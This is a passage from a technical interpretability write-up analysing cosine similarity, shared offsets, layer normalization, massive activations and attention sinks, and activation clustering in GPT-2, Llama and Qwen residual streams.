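| 40 and 50 | 0.995 | 11 | 0.947 |
| 50 and 2,000 | 0.998 | 1,950 | 0.989 |

Before centering, all four pairs would count as near neighbors. An EOS token with a norm of 2,000 would be closer in direction to a token with a norm of 50 than two tokens with a norm of 30 would be to each other, because the remainder makes up a smaller share of a longer vector. Two activations with the same r have a cosine above 0.85, Huang and Hahn's usual threshold, if r is below 0.42.

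The remainder e could still contain information. It has 31 dimensions, enough for a variable with many values, and such a variable would hardly affect the cosine. Searching with e alone would show whether the subspace encodes something besides the shared direction.

### Average cosine and the common offset

The average cosine of a set of activations measures how much they have in common as a group. If we scale each of N activations to norm 1 and call the result x̂ₙ, then

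‖(1/N) Σₙ x̂ₙ‖² = (1/N²) Σₙ Σₘ cos(xₙ, xₘ)

The right-hand side averages over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, which makes almost no difference when N is large. The average cosine is therefore the squared length of the average unit vector. A high value means the activations have a common offset, but that offset may not represent anything about the text.

Researchers noticed such offsets in language models well before NDM. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words in different sentences. In GPT-2 it averaged roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. By the identity above, an average of 0.6 means that the mean of the unit vectors has length about 0.77. Researchers call this anisotropy and often describe the activations as lying in a narrow cone.

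Ethayarajh therefore corrected his measurements by subtracting the average cosine between random words in the same layer. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word shows that context hardly changes its vector if random words average zero, but if they average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than random words. We can't conclude much from the preimages of subspace 9 without a similar comparison to random pairs from the same subspace.

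Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that the offset is concentrated in a few coordinates, which they called "rogue dimensions". The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖), and they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. After the eleventh of GPT-2's twelve layers, three of the 768 coordinates produced 81% of the average cosine, which was 0.64. After the last layer, three produced 97% of the average cosine, which was 0.885. When they set the rogue coordinates of the last layer to zero, GPT-2's predictions barely changed.

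Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found the same effect in Pythia-160m, a small language model. In *Ablating Archetypes*, they sorted activations from layer 6 into clusters, and the average cosine between the centroids fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after they centered the activations. They compare the effect to looking at a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth even though they are far apart. They were concerned that the effect distorts a measure of whether two training runs yield the same dictionary of features. An offset makes any two dictionaries near the average activation look alike, so high agreement may have nothing to do with what the runs learned.

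Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, provides a more extreme case. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared the model's final internal states for ten sentences on unrelated topics and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. When the paper instead averaged the model's outputs over all tokens in each sentence, the average similarity between the resulting vectors was 0.453. Mamba evidently distinguishes the sentences, so the near-perfect similarity shows only that the final states share a large component that hides their differences.

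An offset can also be a side effect of training. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that earlier research traced a common shift in token embeddings to the way Adam, the usual optimizer, scales its updates. That explanation concerns embeddings, so it may not apply to layer 4 of the residual stream, but it is one reason not to assume that a shared direction is meaningful.

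### What centering can and can't correct

Timkey and van Schijndel point out that a common offset and a large variance along one direction are separate problems. A coordinate with the same large value for every token raises all cosines, but the other coordinates determine how those cosines differ. A coordinate that averages zero but varies greatly largely determines which pairs look similar, without raising the average cosine. Subtracting the mean removes the offset but not the variation.

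GPT-2's rogue coordinates have both properties. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three largest, cosines computed from the remaining coordinates explained only 35% of the variance in the original cosines after the eleventh layer, and only 23% after the last layer. Centering the activations made cosines agree better with human judgments of word similarity in most models, but not in GPT-2's final layer, where one to three coordinates still dominated the cosines.

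Subspace 9 probably has the same problem, because Huang and Hahn report that most of its variance lies along the shared direction. In the table above, centering mostly replaces a cosine near 1 with one that is near 1 when both activations are longer than average or both are shorter, and near −1 when one is longer and the other shorter. The centered cosine reflects the remainders only for activations close to the average length.

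The average cosine after centering is even less useful. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K centered vectors have equal norms, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. Centered vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length is the total of all the squared norms and all the dot products between different vectors, so the dot products must cancel the squared norms. The numbers 1, 1, −1 and −1, for example, have two pairs with a cosine of 1 and four with a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3. A thousand such numbers would average about −0.001, although every cosine would be 1 or −1.

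This weakens one of Brzozowski and Chung's conclusions. They describe the average of 0.002 after centering as consistent with centroids that point evenly in all directions. If the centroids have similar norms, that average would be close to zero for almost any arrangement, so we can learn about the model only from the average of 0.362 before centering. For subspace 9, we would need the whole distribution of centered cosines. Peaks near 1 and −1 would indicate a line, and a single peak around zero would indicate that the remainders matter.

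Centering can also make a comparison worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares activations for 169 demographic groups with survey data. The mean activation vector was 0.95 times as long as the activations were on average, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.90 between pairs of activations. Centering raised the overall correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301 in layer 17. But the correlation fell within each of the three types of group where the researchers tried centering, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. They needed the comparisons within types, so they kept the original vectors.

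Timkey and van Schijndel had the most success with standardization, which subtracts the average and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Brzozowski and Chung object that this treats the coordinates of the residual stream as meaningful when they are largely arbitrary. The objection is stronger inside a block that NDM has found. Rotating the coordinates within a block leaves every distance in it unchanged, so NDM's choice of coordinates there is arbitrary, but the cosines after standardization depend on that choice. Whitening avoids this problem because it gives every direction in the block equal variance. The variance estimate should exclude EOS tokens, because their enormous norms would otherwise shrink the difference between 10 and 50 to almost nothing.

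### Why a Euclidean method might isolate this direction

Huang and Hahn don't explain why NDM collected the shared direction in one small block. The loss function suggests a possible explanation, but nobody has tested it.

Points along a line have close neighbors even if the line is long. If 10,000 activations were distributed uniformly between 10 and 50 along u, the nearest neighbor would be only about 0.002 away on average, although two random activations would be about 13 apart. Adding a second, independent variable with the same range to the block would make the nearest neighbor about 100 times as far away. NDM can therefore reduce its loss by putting a direction with large variation in a different block from other variables that vary widely.

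Adding the same vector to every activation leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, so NDM's loss doesn't depend on which block contains the constant part of the offset. A typical direction would have only about 4% of its squared length in a given 32-dimensional block. If most of GPT-2's offset lies in subspace 9, the likely reason is that activations also vary strongly along the offset's direction, as they do along the rogue coordinates.

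Training with cosine similarity could instead favor spreading a large shared offset over many blocks. Activations that share a large offset within a block all have high cosine similarity to one another, so this could lower the loss in all of those blocks without separating any information. One could easily check whether the partitions that Huang and Hahn trained with cosine similarity contain one block with nearly parallel activations, several such blocks, or none.

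The starting point of the training may also matter. Because R begins as the identity matrix, any rogue coordinates start out in a block with only a few others. In Huang and Hahn's measurements for the unrotated partition of layer 4, one block of 96 coordinates accounts for about 70% of the layer's variance. Patching that block produced about 12% of the summed effect in the previous-token test, which matches its share of the dimensions. Training NDM again from a random rotation would test whether it still finds subspace 9.

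We can also check directly whether subspace 9 reflects the rogue dimensions. Huang and Hahn have released their rotation matrices, so we could estimate u from the activations, convert it back to the original coordinates and see whether a few coordinates account for most of its length.

### A graded feature, an offset or a token type

The subspace might represent a graded feature, where a larger norm means more of some property. This is the natural interpretation under the linear representation hypothesis, and it fits the wide range of ordinary norms, from 10 to 50. Norms are small in the middle of words, so the property might be something like how complete the current word or phrase is. But Huang and Hahn looked for a pattern in the norms and found none that they trusted. The norm at EOS is also hard to place on the same scale, since it is 40 times the top of the ordinary range.

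A constant offset can be at most part of the explanation. It would explain why there is no pattern to find and why the cosines are high in every text, since the shared part is always there. But it would not explain why the norms differ, because a constant vector with small, unrelated remainders would give nearly equal norms. For example, if every activation were the sum of 30u and a remainder of norm 3 at right angles to it, where u is the unit vector in the shared direction, all norms would be about 30.1. Something must also change the amount along u.

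The amount along u might instead depend on the type of token, with one level for the middle of a word, another for most other tokens and a third for EOS. This would explain the two regularities that Huang and Hahn found, and it is compatible with the subspace's apparent independence. A variable with three levels can share at most log 3, or 1.1 nats, of information with any other subspace, and less if one level is common and the others rare. Huang and Hahn could therefore find low mutual information even if the current token fully determined the level. But this reading doesn't explain the spread among ordinary tokens unless there are many more than three types.

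The EOS result may depend on the token's position rather than the token itself. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions respond strongly to the first position in a text. In most of GPT-2's layers, tokens in that position had an average pairwise cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Many tools place GPT-2's EOS token at the start of each input. If Huang and Hahn's examples also came from the start, another word in the same place might have an equally large norm. Running the model with EOS in the middle of a text, and with ordinary words at the start, would separate the effect of the token from that of its position.

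Extreme values of this kind, called massive activations, change little with the surrounding text, so it makes sense to analyze them separately. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) do this in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They predict how each vocabulary token's average vector changes from layer to layer, and center the vectors before every comparison. Leaving out the rogue dimensions improved their predictions further.

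With EOS and first tokens removed, a few measurements at layer 4 could distinguish the readings:

- The distribution of a would have separate peaks if there are a few token types, and would be continuous for a graded feature.
- If the token type determines a, a word such as "water" should have almost the same a in every context. If a varies as much for one word as across all words, the current token doesn't determine it.
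- Plotting ‖e‖ against a would show whether the remainder grows with the norm. If it does, the model rescales a whole pattern. If it stays the same size, the model adds a varying amount of u to something unrelated.

The first two measurements need only the stored activations and the tokens they came from. They would also be more informative than reading example texts, because a reader who sees only a few dozen norms could easily miss that the norm depends on something like word frequency or position.

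### The layer-8 subspace in the test of the subject's position

Patching the similar subspace in layer 8 lowered the logit difference by 2.31, compared with 0.78 and 0.30 for the next two subspaces. Huang and Hahn conclude that this subspace does contain meaningful information. In these sentences, that information is the subject's position, but they suggest this may be one use of a more general signal, such as a signal not to attend to certain parts of the text. Such a signal would be hard to recognize in the preimages because it depends on what a later attention head would otherwise do.

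This result is weaker evidence about the shared direction than it may seem, because patching changes only what differs between the two activations. A constant offset can't contribute to the effect, so the 2.31 must come from a change in the amount along u, a change in the remainder, or both.

If the change is in the remainder, the cosine test could miss it. Suppose the activation at the last token is 30u plus 2 units of another direction when the subject's name comes first, and 30u minus 2 units of that direction when it comes second. The cosine between the two activations is 896/904 = 0.99, so each is in the other's preimage at any threshold Huang and Hahn used, but patching one into the other would reverse the component that distinguishes the two name orders. Subtracting the average activation over these sentences would leave two vectors that point in opposite directions.

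The result also doesn't transfer to layer 4, because the subject's position reaches the last token only in layers 7 and 8. The similar subspace in layer 9 has about 18% of the layer's variance but contributed only 1.2 of 45 percentage points in the test with years. A shared direction with varying norms therefore doesn't predict whether a subspace matters for a given task. It would help to check whether u is the same direction in all three layers, which is easy because the residual stream uses the same coordinates throughout.

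A large variance in this subspace would explain why dividing by variance lowers the test's Gini coefficient from 0.63 to 0.38. Huang and Hahn don't report the variances for layer 8, but we can estimate how much larger this one would have to be than the others. With 12 subspaces and a raw coefficient of 0.63, the nine smaller effects must average roughly 0.1. If the leading subspace had ten times the variance of each other subspace, its adjusted effect would fall below those of the next two, and the coefficient would be about 0.40.

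A variance of that size could come from very few tokens. If ordinary tokens have components between 10 and 50 along u, their variance in that direction can't exceed 400. The database has about one MiniPile text for every 600 activations. If each text contributed one EOS token with a norm of 2,000, these tokens would add about 6,500 to the variance. These figures are for layer 4, and Huang and Hahn may have computed the variances from other samples.

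In that case, the score of 0.38 would be a poor measure of how concentrated the subject's position is, because the variation at EOS is unrelated to the last token of a sentence about Mary and John. A fairer denominator would be the variance at that token across many such sentences.

Patching the two parts separately would show how much the causal effect depends on each. One run would replace only the component along u, and another would replace only the remainder. If the first run accounts for most of the 2.31, GPT-2 represents the subject's position by the activation's size along a direction that all texts share. If the second does, the signal is mainly in the remainder, and the preimages that Huang and Hahn found hard to interpret were grouped by the wrong part of the activation.

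## What the norm of a subspace activation does in the model

Layer normalization rescales the whole residual stream vector to a standard size before attention heads and MLPs receive it, so they get each part at a size relative to the norm of the whole vector. Whether the model can use the norm of a subspace activation therefore depends on the size of everything else in the vector.

### Layer normalization

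GPT-2 uses the original form of layer normalization. For a vector x with d entries, it computes

μ = (x₁ + … + x_d) / d

σ = √(((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²) / d)

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

where the gains g and offsets b are learned. Llama and Qwen use a simpler variant, root mean square normalization (RMSNorm), which omits μ and b:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x)

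RMS(x) equals ‖x‖/√d, so dividing x by it gives a vector of norm √d, or about 27.7 for d = 768, before the gains are applied. Multiplying x by a positive number scales x and RMS(x) by the same factor, so the output doesn't change. The same is true of the original LayerNorm, because μ and σ also scale by that factor.

Subtracting μ removes only the average of the vector's own entries, so layer normalization, unlike mean-centering, generally doesn't remove a direction that all tokens share.

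### The share of one subspace

Scaling only one subspace activation doesn't cancel. Suppose the rest of the vector has norm 99.5, and the norm in one subspace takes the values that Huang and Hahn found in subspace 9:

| Norm in the subspace | Norm of the whole vector | Subspace's share | Share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 10% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 111.4 | 45% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 2,002.5 | 99.9% | 5% |

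The shares in a row don't add up to 100% because only the squared norms add up. The calculation also ignores the gains and the subtraction of μ.

When the norm rises from 10 to 50, a component that reads only this subspace gets a signal 4.5 times as strong, so it could use the difference. A rise from 2,000 to 4,000 would be hard for it to detect, since the subspace's share of the total norm only goes from 99.88% to 99.97%. The norm also affects components that don't read the subspace. Their input is 10% weaker at a norm of 50 than at 10, and 20 times weaker at 2,000.

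This complicates subspace patching because a new subspace activation with a larger norm than the old one also weakens every other part of the vector, which may account for some of the measured effect. Rescaling the new activation to the old one's norm before inserting it would be a simple control. It would be most useful for the layer-8 subspace in the test of the subject's position, where norms vary greatly.

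### Massive activations and attention sinks

At a few tokens, one or two entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues named these entries massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), using "activation" to mean a single number rather than the whole vector. They loosely defined a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers for a short sentence qualified, and the largest was about 10,000 times the median.

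In Llama 2 7B, massive activations always occur in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token. Some models, such as Mixtral, also have them at words with little meaning of their own, like "and" and "of".

Sun and colleagues then changed these values in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to infinity on Wikipedia text. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm, and replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts left the perplexity at 5.47. The model's predictions depend on these values being large, but hardly at all on how they vary from text to text.

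Their main known effect is on attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each available token, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then adds up the tokens' value vectors according to these weights. An attention sink is a token that gets much of the weight regardless of what the text is about. The usual account has four steps:

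1. An early MLP writes huge values into a few coordinates of the token's vector. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), this happens abruptly in one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to one entry of the MLP's input, which triggers the huge output once it passes a certain level.
2. The huge values almost entirely determine the denominator in layer normalization, so the other entries shrink to nearly zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that the result in Llama and Qwen is a sparse vector that is nearly constant.
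3. The token's keys are therefore also nearly constant. They are shorter than other tokens' keys, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that they form small angles with the queries, and this is enough to give them high scores.
4. The value vectors hardly vary either, so a head that attends to the sink adds almost the same vector each time. Sun and colleagues call this an implicit bias.

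One hypothesis is that attention sinks help when a head has no useful information to move. The head's attention weights must still add up to 1, and a sink is a harmless place for them to go.

A huge norm is one way to create an attention sink, but models don't need huge norms. Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which every head had an extra learned key and value not tied to any token. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations, because most of the attention went to the extra key. In a normal GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm rises from about 500 to 3,600, mostly in layer 3. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that it stays between about 300 and 500 in a version without layer normalization. The paper suggests that attention in that version may still keep some bias toward the first token.

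### The end-of-sequence token in GPT-2

In GPT-2 Small, the massive activation is mostly in one coordinate. The forum post *the curious case of the bos token* ran the model with the EOS token at the start of the text. Coordinate 447 reached about 3,000 only at this token, and the MLP in layer 2 caused most of the increase. Layer normalization divided the value by roughly 100, as we would expect if this coordinate makes up nearly all of the normalized length of 27.7. Slightly increasing the normalized value raised the attention to the first token in 99.9% of cases across heads and positions in layers 4 to 11.

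The sink depends on the position, and the identity of the token hardly matters. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested this on 300 passages of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for the position to each token's embedding, and the first layer's MLP turns the vector for the first position into a signal with very large values in a few coordinates. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of a passage gave to the first token:

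| Intervention | Average attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| none | 0.563 |
| set the first token's embedding to zero, but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.017 |
| swap the MLP's position signals for the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| stop keys from reading the three coordinates with massive values | 0.367 |
| stop keys from reading three random coordinates | 0.563 |

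The EOS norm of about 2,000 in subspace 9 is plausibly the same massive activation in rotated coordinates. The model and the token are the same, the sizes are similar, and the massive activation has already appeared by layer 4, where Huang and Hahn measured the norm. Neither they nor the studies of attention sinks tested this connection, and it would hold only if the EOS tokens in Huang and Hahn's examples came first in the text.

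If coordinate 447 is close to 3,000 after layer 4, a norm of 2,000 means that subspace 9 contains about 44% of the squared length of that coordinate's axis. One can check this share with the released rotation matrix R by adding up the squares of the 32 entries in column 447 that belong to the subspace. A random 32-dimensional subspace would contain about 4%, which would still give a norm of about 600 at the first token. A large norm at EOS is therefore weak evidence that a subspace has a special role.

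Massive activations don't directly explain the norms of 10 to 50 at ordinary tokens. But every position uses the same MLP weights, and according to the forum post, these weights also raise coordinate 447 at later tokens, though far less. If subspace 9 contains much of this coordinate, part of the variation in norm at ordinary tokens could be a side effect of building the sink. This would help explain why Huang and Hahn found no clear pattern in the norms.

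Other models may not combine the two effects in one subspace. Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. They found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them had massive activations.

### Effects on measures of variance

Because variance depends on squared distances, a few extreme tokens can dominate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. In the middle layer, the share was 97% in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, 99.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, and 78% and 70% in two Gemma 2 models. Leaving out the first position reduced it to 3% in Llama but only to 99.7% in Qwen, so this is not a reliable fix for every model.

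A sparse autoencoder can get a high score by reconstructing this one direction well. If w is the direction's share of the variance and its reconstruction is nearly perfect, then

unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 learned features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. A single feature can represent the dominant direction, or several can do so together if each points partly along it and their other parts cancel out. Each run produced a different combination. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction, the share of the top 50 features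 with a match rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

In layer 9 of GPT-2, none of NDM's subspaces has more than about 22% of the variance. If one direction had 97% of it, as Delisle and Tan found in layer 6, that direction would have to be spread over at least five subspaces. More likely, Huang and Hahn's samples contained few or no first tokens. Delisle and Tan cut their texts to 128 tokens, which makes first tokens fairly common. If Huang and Hahn's layer 8 samples were similar to their layer 9 samples, extreme tokens are a less likely cause of the high variance in layer 8, and the variation would have to come from ordinary text.

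### Where the norm of the whole vector is nearly constant

Guda reports in a 2026 forum post that residual stream vectors lie in a "thin shell", where norms vary very little compared with the size of the space. Guda concludes that most of the variation that could distinguish one state from another is in direction. This seems to conflict with a subspace whose norm varies fivefold among ordinary tokens.

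The conflict disappears because a large change in the subspace norm can change the norm of the whole vector only slightly. In the example above, raising the subspace norm from 10 to 50 increased the norm of the whole vector by only 11%. If subspace norms were spread evenly between 10 and 50 and the norm of the rest of the vector stayed at 99.5, the norm of the whole vector would have a coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its average) of about 3%.

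Some of the constancy also comes from having many dimensions. For independent, normally distributed entries, the coefficient of variation of the norm is about 1/√(2d), or 1.1% for d = 4,096 and 12.5% for d = 32. A nearly constant norm is therefore not evidence that the model keeps the norm fixed, and the norm should vary more in small subspaces. A range from 10 to 50 is still much wider than chance would produce in 32 dimensions.

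Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the coefficient of variation in seven models, three quarters of the way through the layers. These are four of their results, averaged over ten kinds of text:

| Model | Last token of the prompt | All tokens of the prompt | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
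| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

In Llama and Qwen, the norm is nearly constant at the last token of a prompt but not over the whole prompt, mainly because of the attention sink at the first position. If 99 tokens have norm 100 and one has norm 2,000, the average is 119 and the standard deviation is 189, a coefficient of variation of 159%. After the first few tokens, the variation settles at a much lower level. In models with massive activations at periods or other later tokens, the norm should be unusual there as well.

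Gemma doesn't fit the thin-shell description even at the last token. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to its architecture, which also normalizes each component's output before adding it to the stream. The base version of Llama is also an exception because its norms vary widely when it generates text freely.

### Whether concepts lie in the direction or the norm

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether the norm contains information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity. They trained three linear classifiers, called probes, for each concept: one on the activations, one on the activations scaled to norm 1, and one on the norm alone. Scaling to norm 1 barely reduced accuracy, while the probes trained on the norm alone performed near chance. This was true even in Gemma, where the norm varies widely.

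The result applies to the norm of the whole vector, so it doesn't settle the question for subspaces. Changing the norm in one subspace and nothing else also changes the whole vector's direction. In the example above, the vectors with subspace norms of 10 and 50 are 21 degrees apart. A probe trained on vectors of norm 1 could use this difference, and its success would be counted as evidence for direction even though the difference comes from a subspace's norm. To test subspace 9, one would train a probe on the norm of its activation.

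Steering experiments show a different role for the norm of the whole vector. Steering changes a model's behavior by pushing its activations toward a direction s associated with a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the change in direction from the change in norm:

y = β‖x‖ (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here s and v are unit vectors, and v points along the part of x orthogonal to s. The number γ sets the cosine between the new activation and s, and β scales the norm. At a strong setting, γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Measures of the target behavior, such as the share of positive continuations, changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The norm therefore mainly affected how stable the generated text was.

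However, keeping the norm fixed isn't decisive in every method. When the same multiple of s was added to every activation, restoring the original norm afterwards made little difference.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a larger norm leaves more capacity for information other than the concept. This is hard to reconcile with layer normalization, which cancels the scaling factor β before the next component reads the vector. But β doesn't cancel in the residual stream. The next component gets the same input whatever β is and writes the same update Δ, so the new state is βy₁ + Δ, where y₁ is the steered activation for β = 1. This state has the same direction as y₁ + Δ/β, so with β = 1.2 the update has 17% less weight relative to what is already in the stream.

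A larger norm may therefore help because it dampens the later layers' responses to an unusual activation. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. One could keep the norm unchanged, reduce the later updates by the same factor, and check whether the perplexity improves as much.

### Codes that use magnitude

Some networks do store information in magnitude. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) studies recurrent networks, which carry one state vector from step to step, trained to memorize and repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, stored the token at each position using a different scale rather than a different direction. The researchers compare this to an onion, because any direction cuts through several layers. Networks with 128 or more units learned a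 separate linear subspace for each position, though the researchers consider these representations also compatible with the onion mechanism.

A simplified example shows how the cosine test can miss such a code. Let a, b and c be orthogonal unit vectors, each representing a token. We encode a two-token sequence by adding the first token's vector to a tenth of the second's, so "a, b" becomes a + 0.1b and "a, c" becomes a + 0.1c. The cosine between them is 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99, so a search for either would retrieve both, and a reader would conclude that the vector represents only the first token.

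Huang and Hahn cite this work in their caveat about the linear representation hypothesis. A transformer could use such a code, since layer normalization preserves the ratio between the two parts. It may have less need for one, because its residual stream has many more dimensions than the networks that relied on magnitude alone. Subtracting the offset a before the search would make the second token easy to read, as with other shared offsets.

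## Sorting activations into clusters by direction or by region

NDM gives each token a position in about a dozen subspaces at once, whereas clustering whole activations places it in a single group of tokens with similar activations. The groups depend on how we measure similarity. K-means on activations scaled to norm 1 compares only their directions. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) models where activations lie in the space and how they spread out, so their norms matter too.

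### K-means on vectors of norm 1

The k-means experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Its author cut each document to 512 tokens and recorded the residual stream after layer 20 at every position except the first. The procedure had four steps:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation and divide the result by its norm.
2. Run k-means with 64 clusters on a random sample of 1 million. The algorithm repeatedly reassigns the vectors and updates the centroids.
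3. Split each cluster in two by running k-means on its members alone. Five rounds of splitting give 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 clusters.
4. Assign each of the nearly 25 million activations to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids.

The distances are Euclidean, but the norms from before step 1 can't affect them. The squared distance between two vectors u and v of norm 1 is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so the distance between two activations that lie in the same direction from the average is zero, even if one was originally ten times as far from the average as the other.

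The result is still not quite the same as clustering by cosine. A centroid is an average of unit vectors, so its norm is below 1 unless all its members point the same way. If a unit vector x has a cosine of c with a centroid m, then

‖x − m‖² = 1 + ‖m‖² − 2c‖m‖ = (1 − c²) + (‖m‖ − c)²

Suppose a unit vector x has a cosine of 0.5 with two centroids, one of norm 0.9 and one of norm 0.5. The squared distances are 0.91 and 0.75, so x joins the second cluster, whose members are more spread out. Activations that fit no cluster well will tend to collect in such loose clusters. Rescaling the centroids to norm 1 would prevent this.

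Tokens with extreme norms could also distort the average in step 1, since Delisle and Tan's results suggest that leaving out the first position doesn't remove them all in Qwen2.5-7B. If one token in 500 had an activation with 200 times the typical norm, and these activations all pointed in the same direction, they would shift the average by 0.4 times the typical norm. Subtracting that average would give every ordinary activation the same offset, so unrelated activations would have a cosine of about 0.14 instead of zero. Excluding activations with extreme norms from the average would avoid this.

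The author read the clusters and found recognizable categories even among the first 64, including adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names and drug codes. The noun cluster split into physical and abstract nouns, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits made less sense. For example, the verb cluster split into two halves that both contained "is", "was", "are" and "be". Several of the smallest clusters consisted of the word "in", with separate clusters for its use after a verb, in medical texts and at the start of a sentence.

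### The decoy test

To check the readings without relying on one person's judgment, the author gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 text snippets. One set contained the 20 snippets from a single cluster that were closest to its centroid. The decoy set contained one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. Each snippet marked the relevant token and showed up to 25 tokens on either side. The model had to pick the set that came from one cluster, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

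The experiment included 500 trials for each level of the tree, from 64 to 2,048 clusters, and 500 for an SAE with 65,536 features trained on the same layer. The judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for SAE features. The score was already close to its maximum with 64 clusters.

The gap is too large to be chance, but the author gives a reason it may be misleading. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so the best 20 were the top 0.01%. Each SAE feature had only about 39 candidates on average, so its best 20 included many weak examples, which are often hard to interpret. The figure of 39 is 2.55 million activations divided by the number of features, which is correct only if the 2.55 million counts each active feature separately, since an SAE usually has many active features per token. Either way, a fair comparison would take the same fraction of candidates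 from clusters and features, or draw the snippets at random from all members of each.

Using random members of each cluster would also make the test more informative about the clusters. In a collection of millions of activations, the 20 nearest neighbors of almost any activation probably have similar texts. One could check this by picking random activations and running the same test on the 20 nearest neighbors of each. If the judge still scored 97%, this would show that nearby activations have similar texts, but not that k-means had found meaningful boundaries between them.

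The decoys were also easy to reject. If all 20 snippets in one set mark the word "in" and the other set marks 20 different words, the judge can tell them apart without understanding the context. Decoys with the same marked word would test whether "in" in medical texts differs from "in" after a verb.

### Replacing an activation with a centroid

The author then tested whether the centroids affect the model's output. If h is the activation at the last token of a prompt, μ the average activation and m a centroid, the patched activation is

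h_patched = μ + ‖h − μ‖ · m/‖m‖

The patch keeps the activation's original distance from the average and changes only its direction. One centroid came from a cluster of "org" tokens in Java import statements. Qwen normally continued a prompt ending in "import java" with packages that begin with "java". With the patch, it continued as if the last token had been "org", with packages such as "org.junit.Test". Another centroid, for sentence-ending periods, made the model start a new sentence in the middle of an unfinished one.

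Two examples can't show how often this works. The patch also replaces the entire activation, including everything the model had computed at that position about the earlier text, so patching in a single member of the cluster might have the same effect. Comparing the effects of patching in the cluster average and a single member would show whether averaging removes anything irrelevant.

Keeping an activation's distance from the average μ also doesn't preserve its norm, which is its distance from the origin. For example, if μ is (10, 0), the activation (13, 4) is 5 away from μ and has a norm of 13.6. Moving it to (5, 0), on the other side of μ, keeps the distance at 5 but reduces the norm to 5. Later layers' updates then have more weight relative to the patched activation, so part of an effect could come from the change in norm.

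### Regions with a center and local directions

Shafran and colleagues keep the original coordinates and norms. Their MFA describes the data as many Gaussian regions, clouds of points that are densest at the center and thin out faster in some directions than in others. An activation from region k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the region's centroid. The matrix W_k has R columns, the loadings, which span the region's local subspace. The R numbers in z give the position within that subspace and follow a standard normal distribution. The last term, ε, is noise that is independent in each coordinate, with variances on the diagonal of a matrix Ψ that all regions share. The covariance of region k is therefore

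C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

and the density of the whole mixture is

p(x) = Σₖ π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k)

where N is the Gaussian density and π_k is the share of activations that the model expects from region k. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that x belongs to region k:

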